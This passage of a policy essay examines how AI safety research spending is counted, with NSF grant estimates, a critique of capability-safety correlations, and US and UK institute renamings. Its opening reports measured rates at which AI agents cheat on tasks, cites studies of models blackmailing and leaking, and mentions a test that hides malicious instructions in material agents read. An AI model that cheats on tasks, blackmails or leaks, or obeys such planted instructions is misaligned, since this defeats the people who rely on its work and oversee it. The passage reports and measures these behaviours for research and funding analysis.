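Research on cheating would deserve a discount if cheating went away as models improved, but the tracker's results only partly support that. An agent that can do a task properly has less reason to cheat, and both Google and Anthropic have newer models that cheat less often than their older ones. However, the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies could have more capable models, better training against cheating, or both, and data on 20 models from a handful of developers can't separate these explanations. The ranking also changes on another of the tracker's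 tests, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest there, which is hard to explain if general capability determines both results.

The individual rates are uncertain too. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or the best Gemini 4 model's. Rates also depend heavily on the task. Claude Fable 5.2's rate here, for instance, is far below the 34% in peralice's small experiment.

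Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it checked for it in its cybersecurity tests, and regards its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each, with no clear downward trend, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behavior alongside raw capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

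The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% does show that frequent cheating is avoidable in current agents, at least on these tasks. Measuring how much of the gap is due to safety research would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without that research.

### Why a correlation can mislead a funder

Developers have the most reason to protect their most powerful models, and this alone can produce a high correlation between capability and safety scores. Suppose four models, from least to most capable, resist 20, 25, 22 and 18 of 100 attacks. The correlation is −0.4. The developers of the two most capable models then add safety training, which raises their scores to 80 and 90 and the correlation to 1. By Ren and colleagues' test, capability would appear to have produced the improvement, though safety training produced all of it.

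In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark based on AI laws and policies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores entirely because filters blocked the prompts before the models saw them. Wang and colleagues' data on blackmail and leaking also suggest that developers influence these behaviors, since the behaviors' correlations with capability averaged close to zero among models from the same company.

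A successful grant could cause the correlation between safety and capability that later counts against it. If a new training method makes models more truthful and every leading company adopts it, the best models will all be more truthful, and truthfulness will seem to be a by-product of capability. Ren and colleagues accept that widely used techniques can make a safety property correlate with capability in this way, and suggest that researchers then move on to other problems. This is sensible advice about the next grant, but the earlier one would still have made models more truthful.

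Rank correlations also don't measure how much a property improves. If four models, ordered from least to most capable, resist 1, 2, 3 and 4 of 100 attacks, the correlation with capability is perfect, but nobody should expect scaling to solve the problem soon. Ren and colleagues partly address this by also measuring the slope, which is how much the safety score rises with capability. Even a steep slope may not be enough reason to discount the research. If each generation of models makes a tenth as many dangerous errors as the last, research that achieves the same improvement one generation earlier could prevent a disaster.

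Supporters of discounting can answer that an earlier improvement is only worth having if the research doesn't also bring forward more dangerous models. Training on human preferences made language models easier to direct and also much more useful as products. Critch similarly worried that robustness research would speed up deployment. The worry is reasonable, but a correlation across finished models doesn't measure this risk, because a method could improve a property that tracks capability without making the model better at anything else.

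### A warning about the benchmark

Multiplying each grant by one minus the correlation would not give a valid discount, because a correlation isn't the share of an improvement that would have happened anyway. Under that formula, a $100,000 grant to improve scores on TruthfulQA would count as $18,800, while the same amount spent on removing knowledge of biological weapons would count as $187,500, more than the funder spent.

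The test is more useful for checking the evidence that an applicant proposes to collect. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. If an applicant's only measure of success is a benchmark on which bigger models do better, the panel should ask for the same model's safety and general capability scores before and after the intervention. Robustness researchers already do something similar when they report how many harmless requests a model still answers after they train it to resist attacks.

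Ren and colleagues doubt that asking researchers to hold the model fixed is enough, because such norms have been weak. Early research on image corruption used scores that controlled for capability, but later researchers moved away from them. A funder is better placed than a research community to prevent this, because it can make a fixed-model comparison a condition of the grant.

A low correlation alone shouldn't count in a grant's favor. A benchmark that graded models by coin flips would have a correlation near zero, and some real benchmarks have comparable flaws. A program that calls every record unsafe scores 0.690 on R-Judge's official scale. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

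If the fixed-model comparison shows a large gain in capability and almost none in safety, the panel has good grounds to exclude the grant. If it shows gains in both and the safety gain addresses a severe failure, the panel should count the whole grant and report the capability gain next to it. Anyone who thinks faster progress cancels the benefit can then subtract the grant from the total.

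## How much does a spending total change with the counting rule?

The main evidence for NSF is a Federation of American Scientists study of grants from the agency's computing directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. For an AI budget of $800 million a year, the study's figures imply more than $100 million of AI safety research under one counting rule and perhaps $5 million under another.

### How the analysts sorted the grants

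The analysts searched NSF's award database for nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "RL" (reinforcement learning). They wanted to catch nearly every AI grant, so they accepted many irrelevant results. The search returned about 1,000 grants a year, and they randomly sampled 100 from each year.

They discarded the grants that weren't about AI and sorted the rest by main aim. Four categories covered trustworthy AI, and two more, "capabilities" and "applications", allowed a comparison. "Capabilities" meant attempts to make AI systems more competent, along with general resources such as computing clusters. "Applications" meant using existing methods in another field, such as testing a climate hypothesis with rainfall data. Some grants also got a second or third label. For example, work on a method that performed better on a benchmark and was easier to interpret would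 be labeled capabilities first and interpretability second.

| Category | Share of the directorate's AI money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All four, as a main aim | Usually 10% to 15% |
| All four, including secondary aims | Roughly 18% |

The privacy figures come from the body of the study, while its summary reports a rise from 0.1% to about 5%. The combined share for trustworthy AI showed no clear trend over the five years.

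The fairness category covers only work on making models less biased. Many abstracts also promised to involve researchers from underrepresented groups, and the analysts rightly ignored those promises. A search for words like "underrepresented" would have made fairness research look much larger.

The study has no category for ethics, law and society, so even its highest figure leaves out part of what umbrella programs fund. Nobody seems to have repeated it for grants made since 2022.

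### Three totals from the same grants

The Federation of American Scientists put NSF's AI funding at nearly $800 million a year. Multiplying that figure by the shares above gives a total for the whole agency, on the large assumption that its other directorates divide their AI money the way the computing directorate does.

Counting everything in full is the simplest rule. Privacy's share changed too much for one figure to describe it, so this calculation uses 3%, which brings the four components to 13% of $800 million, or $104 million. Including every grant with a secondary aim in trustworthy AI raises the total to 18%, or $144 million.

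The second rule counts only a fraction of each component's spending, called its weight. The illustrative weights used here are 50% for interpretability, 30% for robustness, and 10% each for fairness and privacy. They are based on the judgment that some work in every component bears on severe risks, but nobody has measured how much.

The third rule counts only projects that study advanced systems. The analysts didn't record what kind of system each project studied, so this calculation needs another invented number. Suppose projects on advanced systems received 5% of the money in each component. A low figure is reasonable because almost all of these grants predate ChatGPT.

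| Component | Share | In full | Weight | Weighted | Advanced systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6% | $48 million | 30% | $14.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Interpretability | 2% | $16 million | 50% | $8.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Fairness | 2% | $16 million | 10% | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |
| Privacy | 3% | $24 million | 10% | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Total | 13% | $104 million | | $26.4 million | $5.2 million |

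The total under the first rule is 20 times the total under the third, although the grants are the same.

Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers is a rough check on the smallest total, $5.2 million. If AI safety's share of funding equaled its share of papers, their 0.5% for 2020 would be $4 million, which is close to that total. Their 6.4% for 2025 would be about $51 million. Papers are a poor proxy for dollars, but the difference suggests that the third rule would give a much larger total for recent grants than for those in the study.

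Counting by program name gives a different total. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that programs dedicated to trustworthy AI, such as the one on fairness with Amazon, received around $20 million a year. If that is right, about four fifths of the $104 million went through ordinary grant programs whose names don't mention trustworthiness. The $20 million is only coincidentally close to the weighted total of $26.4 million, which adds up fractions of grants from across the agency.

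### How much could chance have changed the shares?

The analysts called their figures "neither exact nor conclusive", and a reported share of 2% could rest on one or two grants. If 60 of the 100 abstracts from one year were about AI and those grants were of equal size, one fairness grant would make up 1.7% of the AI total and two would make up 3.3%.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with such a sample. Let p be the true share of fairness grants, and suppose the sample contains exactly one. The upper limit is the value of p at which a sample of 60 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing one or none:

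(1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 = 0.025, so p ≈ 8.9%

The lower limit is the value at which the sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing at least one:

1 − (1 − p)^60 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.04%

On a base of $800 million, that range runs from about $0.3 million to $71 million.

Combining the five years makes the estimate much more precise. With 300 AI grants, a 2% share means six awards, and the same method gives an interval from 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly $6 million to $34 million. That interval is still too wide to show whether NSF spent more on fairness or on interpretability.

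The growth in privacy research is also less certain than it looks. With 60 AI grants in each year's sample, the figures for 2018 and 2022 might represent no privacy grants in the first year and four in the last. If NSF's priorities hadn't changed and those four grants had fallen randomly among the 120 sampled grants, all four would have landed in the same year about 12% of the time. An average-sized grant would be at least 1% of any sample of 100 or fewer, so the 0.1% in the study's summary probably represents one very small award.

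Differences in grant size make all these estimates less certain, because the study reports shares of money. If 59 grants were worth $500,000 each and the one fairness grant was worth $5 million, fairness would get 14.5% of the money instead of 1.7%. The intervals above don't account for this, so they are too narrow.

Sorting mistakes could affect the total as much as chance. About 87% of the AI money went to projects whose main aim was capabilities or applications. If a twentieth of that money belonged under robustness, correcting the mistake would add 4.35 percentage points, or about $35 million, to robustness's share. A panel that gave research less weight for making AI more capable would face the same difficulty, because it would also have to decide where capabilities research ends.

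### Which budget do the shares apply to?

The computing directorate accounted for only about half of NSF's AI spending in fiscal year 2021, $344 million of $701.78 million, according to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2023 budget request. Applying the 13% to the directorate alone gives $44.7 million. The agency's total would be $68 million if the rest of NSF devoted half that share to trustworthy AI, and $91 million if it devoted the same share.

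Other directorates might easily differ. The mathematics and physical sciences directorate spent $110.63 million on AI that year, and many of its grants may use AI to study something else. The social science directorate spent $15.06 million. Even if all of that went to research on ethics, law and society, adding it would change the total by less than the choice of privacy figures could.

NSF's total AI budget also changes from year to year. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter in the 2026 request put planned AI spending for 2024 at $635.65 million. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives $965.18 million for 2025 and requests $655.23 million for 2027. At a constant 13% share, spending on trustworthy AI would appear to rise from $83 million in 2024 to $125 million in 2025, then fall to $85 million in 2027, without any change in NSF's priorities.

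Those priorities have probably changed. NSF's 2023 request listed fairness, ethics and accountability among its AI research topics. The 2026 list had explainability and robustness but none of those three, and the 2027 list has "interpretability, control and robustness". The 2027 request would also eliminate the social science directorate's research budget. None of these documents gives separate amounts for the topics, but the changes are a good reason not to apply 2018–2022 shares to today's spending.

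NSF now reports investing "over $700 million each year" on its page *Super Intelligence*, which was renamed under a September 2026 executive order about what agencies should call AI. The figure covers both research on AI and the use of AI for discovery throughout science and engineering. The total could therefore include the work of a biologist who uses a neural network to classify cells but does no AI research that a safety panel would consider.

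Extending the estimate to the whole government would be even less reliable. SCSP (2024), a think tank on technological competition, put federal spending on AI research and development at roughly $3 billion a year. It complained that agencies' reporting of this spending isn't standardized, timely or accurate, especially for individual programs. Thirteen percent of $3 billion is $390 million, but using that figure would mean assuming that the National Institutes of Health chooses AI projects the way NSF's computer scientists do.

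### The choice that matters most

The following table starts from the $104 million total and changes one decision at a time:

| Decision | Total becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Count only projects on advanced systems | $5.2 million | −$98.8 million |
| Apply the shares only to the computing directorate | $51 million | −$53 million |
| Leave out robustness | $56 million | −$48 million |
| Include grants with secondary aims in full | $144 million | +$40 million |
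| Leave out privacy | $80 million | −$24 million |
| Leave out fairness | $88 million | −$16 million |

Restricting the total to advanced systems changes it most. The size of the change depends on the invented 5%, but another decision in the table would matter more only if projects on advanced systems had received about half of the money, which is very unlikely for those years. The argument over robustness is also largely about the kind of system.

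Fairness makes the smallest difference to the spending total, though it gets much of the attention when people argue about whether trustworthy AI is safety research. Excluding every fairness grant would lower the total by about 15%, while excluding robustness research on narrow models could lower it by more than 40%.

The table overstates how much secondary aims add to the total, because it counts a project's whole budget when safety is its second aim. If a quarter of each such budget went to safety, the extra 5% of AI money would add only $10 million.

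### Why publish a table?

Fairness and interpretability each come to $16 million, so someone who counted only fairness would publish the same total for AI safety research as someone who counted only interpretability, even though they would disagree about every grant in it. A table that breaks the total down by component shows the disagreement.

A breakdown by category also lets readers apply their own weights. Raising the weight for robustness by 10 percentage points adds $4.8 million to the total, while the same increase for interpretability adds $1.6 million. A reader who thinks 30% is too high for robustness can easily recalculate the total, but not if the only published figure is $26.4 million.

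The table should separate advanced systems from narrow ones within each component, because that distinction changes the total most. It should also give the number of grants behind each figure, so readers can tell whether a 2% share represents two awards or 200. The Federation of American Scientists made its sample and labels public, so critics can move a grant to another category and recalculate.

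A new study wouldn't need a sample. The original search found about 5,000 grants, and Silva and Oduro have used a language model to sort almost 14 times as many papers. Using a model to sort every abstract would remove the sampling error, and people could check the doubtful cases.

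## Who gains and who loses from a broad or a narrow definition?

At least one public demand on governments gets easier or harder to meet depending on how they count. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in 2024, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For an agency with the $800 million AI budget used in the previous section, a third is about $267 million. The estimates in that section would leave the agency this far from the target:

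| What the agency counts | Total | Share of budget | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI projects on advanced systems only | $5.2 million | 0.65% | $261 million |
| All projects with trustworthy AI as their main aim | $104 million | 13% | $163 million |
| Projects with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim as well | $144 million | 18% | $123 million |

Moving from the narrowest count to the broadest closes more than half of the gap without any new money. The agency could close the rest by redefining its AI budget. If half of the $800 million paid for using AI in other sciences, and the agency excluded that half, the target would fall to $133 million, which is less than the broadest total.

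The paper's list of research problems is narrower than the phrase "safety and ethical use". It covers robustness, interpretability, dangerous capabilities, alignment, and ways to reduce bias and include the values of different populations, but only for "generalist, autonomous AI systems". Research on bias would therefore count towards the third if it studied a chatbot, but not if it studied a simple lending model. The list has no separate entry for privacy. An official who wanted to report good progress could easily quote the phrase and ignore the list.

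### A larger coalition or a clearer gap

A broad definition most obviously benefits officials who have a target to meet. It also benefits fairness and privacy researchers, who can then apply for money that a legislature sets aside for safety.

People who worry mainly about catastrophes could gain or lose from a broad definition. As an example of a gain, suppose a legislature has 100 members. Thirty would vote for research on catastrophic risks from AI and 30 for research on discrimination and other present harms, with five members in both groups. Neither cause has a majority, but a bill that covers both gets 55 votes. If the bill provides $100 million and the agency spends a fifth of it on catastrophic risks, research on those risks gets $20 million instead of nothing.

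But suppose a separate $50 million bill on severe risks would have passed with votes from some other members. By joining the coalition, its supporters then lost $30 million for work on those risks. They will also find it harder to complain, since the government can point to $100 million of "AI safety" spending. The philosophical case for the broad definition doesn't show which situation a country is in.

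A narrow definition makes neglect of severe risks easy to see, and a figure of 0.65% gives advocates a stronger argument than 18% does. But it also gives people who work on discrimination less reason to defend the budget, and they may come to see it as competing with their own work.

### Two camps that rarely collaborate

A nominal coalition may not mean much if its members don't work together. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure whether they do. They kept 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labeled each by its vocabulary. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

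By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. When they shuffled the labels at random many times, they almost never got a division that strong. The links between the camps depend on few people and papers. About 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of those links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of collaborations within one camp to 90.7%.

These figures don't show that the camps are hostile, since researchers in most specialties write mainly with each other. People who study neural networks' internal workings have little practical need for an expert on discrimination law. The camps are also less separate than the main figure suggests, because 51% of the authors in the network had a record that mixed safety and ethics vocabulary. Still, a government that funds both camps under one name shouldn't assume that it is getting joint research.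 If it wants joint research, it could offer grants that require it.

### Does each camp distract from the other?

Critics of research on existential risk say that it takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. These critics fear that justice will always have to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative disaster.

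Some people on the other side think attention to present harms is the distraction. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Engineers can also find demands for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a model, so they may see such research as money spent on criticism they can't use.

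There is some evidence on public opinion against the distraction argument. A 2025 paper by Hoes and Gilardi, listed in the references of *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), is titled *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. But although people can worry about existential risks and immediate harms at the same time, an agency has to divide its budget between them.

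Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers gives a rough idea of how research changed. Safety's share of papers grew, while the share for ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Because the conferences grew, the number of ethics papers still rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, so safety research hasn't simply displaced ethics research. But at the machine learning and language processing conferences, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. A count of papers also can't rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety hadn't become so popular.

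Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between present and future risks, which they say often have similar causes and solutions. Some methods, such as ways to find misleading correlations, do apply to both. But a panel with one grant left must still choose between an audit of hiring software and a test for deceptive models.

### Whose harm counts?

Silva and Oduro have a deeper objection to the narrow definition. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he stood for all of humanity. Silva and Oduro argue that people who define AI safety narrowly repeat this mistake when they call a disaster that could reach that man a catastrophe but call even severe harm to Black people bias.

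One study found that only 11.3% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none mentions Black communities. Company policies follow a similar pattern. Most frontier developers' safety frameworks require action when a model becomes dangerous in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, but don't require it for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions.

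Part of the result follows from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. Their rules send most research on social bias to the ethics class, so they should expect to find little about race in the remaining papers. They acknowledge the problem and offer a measure that doesn't depend on the classes. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three describe racial harm in safety vocabulary.

That measure records how researchers talk but doesn't explain why. Many safety papers name no victims, and more than a third describe no harm at all, as one would expect of a paper about a network's internal computations. A defender of the narrow definition can also argue that an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would kill Black people along with everyone else, and might well hit poorer communities hardest.

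This is a good reply to the charge that only some people's deaths count as catastrophic, but it doesn't answer Silva and Oduro's best example, which is harm done by safety measures. Several of the papers they found show that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. A filter might, for instance, block ordinary sentences in that dialect as abusive. Researchers published this work as ethics, but anyone who evaluates a safeguard ought to know which groups it harms.

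The objection is also a reason for people with a narrow definition to state how severe a harm must be to count, and to apply that threshold regardless of who is harmed. If a general-purpose model used in thousands of hospitals kept missing the same fatal illness in Black patients, the deaths could exceed those in many scenarios that safety researchers study. A panel shouldn't exclude research on preventing such a failure merely because it is also discrimination.

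### From safety to security in Britain

Governments have changed these definitions since 2025. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, while the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025).

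Kyle (2025), a letter from the technology secretary to a parliamentary committee, explains the change. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other programs in Kyle's department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. Kyle also warns that risks might come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them.

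The new remit doesn't match the narrow definition, because it includes fraud, which is terrible for its victims but isn't a global catastrophe. Most discrimination isn't one either, yet the government kept fraud and dropped discrimination, so severity can't have been the only test. Silva and Oduro could fairly cite this to support their argument, though the British government seems to have based its choice more on crime and national security than on race.

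Critics said the change left people unprotected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had removed from the AI Security Institute's work, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle's letter, written ten days after the announcement, partly answers this concern. Dividing the work between programs is reasonable if the one responsible for bias has enough money, which is easier to check when a government publishes each program's funding separately.

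Research on severe risks kept its funding. In March 2025, weeks after changing its name, the AI Security Institute opened a fund that offers up to £200,000 per project for research on "AI safety and security", according to its *Grants* page. The institute's 20 systemic safety projects also went ahead.

### Changing words in Washington

The American changes went further. In early March 2025, NIST told scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update. People had argued for years over whether these terms meant the same thing, but the instruction applied to all three.

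That June, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complains of "censorship and regulations" but tells the center to keep evaluating "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That description is mostly right about dangerous misuse but less clearly right about loss of control, which isn't among the statement's examples.

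TRAILS hosted the first plenary of the institute's consortium of outside partners. In May 2026 the consortium dropped "Safety" from its name, FedScoop reported. NIST said the new name reflected expanded goals that include AI innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). Work on measurement and evaluation continues there. Searching for government bodies with "safety" in their names would therefore give the exaggerated impression that the United States had abandoned the subject.

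The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, websites and other documents, except where a statute is involved. The order gives the new term the legal meaning of the old one, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). It also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

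This could confuse readers of a table of research spending. AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, so a budget line for "super intelligence safety" would seem to use the narrowest definition. Under the order, however, it could include a study of a bank's lending model.

Other politicians don't plan to follow. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use the new term only for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence. If Lieu is right, Congress, with frontier models in mind, could set aside money for super intelligence safety, and an agency could report spending it on almost any kind of AI.

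### The cancelled grants

NSF cancelled grants as well as changing its vocabulary. Its *Updates on Priorities* (2025) gives diversity, environmental justice and misinformation as examples of subjects whose awards the agency has terminated, and calls artificial intelligence a priority. By May 21, 2025, NSF had listed 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Lakhani's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation* (2025) reports that a judge declined that September to halt more than 1,600 of the terminations while a lawsuit continued. Courts have restored some other grants.

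AI research wasn't the main target of the grant terminations. A later tally in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* shows 85 terminated grants from the computing directorate, worth $44.6 million, compared with 417 in science education, worth $322.7 million. Computing made up about 7% of the tally's total value.

The wording of grants seems to have influenced which ones were cut. NSF had reviewed awards that contained words related to diversity, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025), though it tells applicants that it has no list of words to avoid. One researcher suspected that their grant on AI literacy was cancelled because its abstract contained the word "misinformation."

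Before that, in October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz had published a list of 3,483 grants that he said promoted diversity or "neo-Marxist" ideas. Slightly more than half of the terminated grants in an early count were on the list, according to Education Week (2025). The terms used to compile the list included "biased" and "status", which are also ordinary technical words, as NCSA's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage* points out. The largest grant on the list was more than $29 million for a supercomputing center whose machines support AI research.

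### Did bundling expose safety research or protect it?

There is some evidence that sharing a label with fairness was a mistake for safety researchers. NIST's instruction covered both subjects, and a word search can catch a robustness grant that promises to reduce "biased" predictions. Kelley and DiMolfetta report in *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* that the cuts also reached projects on deepfake detection and on protecting computer-controlled machinery. But those subjects mostly count as AI safety only under the broad definition, so their loss is weak evidence about research on severe risks.

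A study of health research gives a better idea of how such cuts can work. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told staff to have diversity language removed from awards that didn't support diversity activities. NIH also uses software that reads the text of awards to calculate its spending on each subject. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) followed projects that NIH had classified as minority health research. Of the projects whose summaries stayed the same, 99.4% kept the classification, compared with 15.7% of those whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although the projects kept their funding.

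Of 50 randomly chosen projects that lost the classification, 42 had met its definition the year before, according to reviewers who didn't know the projects' status. The official total therefore fell partly because of edits to the summaries. Xie and colleagues can't tell from the edited text whether the research changed too.

Editing didn't help when officials objected to the subject itself. NIH terminated awards that named sexual and gender minorities 37.8 percentage points more often than comparable awards. If NSF worked the same way, a robustness project might keep its grant by deleting a sentence about underrepresented students, but a project on racial bias would lose its grant. The comparison is imperfect, since NSF canceled some awards apparently because of a word.

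TRAILS began with a mission to help marginalized communities and was still announcing new awards in August 2026, which suggests that bundling didn't doom it. Its technical researchers might never have received their share of the $20 million without the rest of the institute, since the White House had presented it as part of a package on rights and safety. The same bundling may have put that money at risk under the next administration.

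A few institutes and news reports aren't enough evidence to settle the question. A good test would match NSF grants on the same technical problem, some with fairness language in their abstracts and some without, and compare how many survived. It would have to record edits as well as cancellations, and it should separate out disruptions unrelated to vocabulary. For example, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026 over alleged failures to disclose foreign funding. The grants covered a wide range of subjects, and a narrower definition of safety wouldn't have protected any of them.
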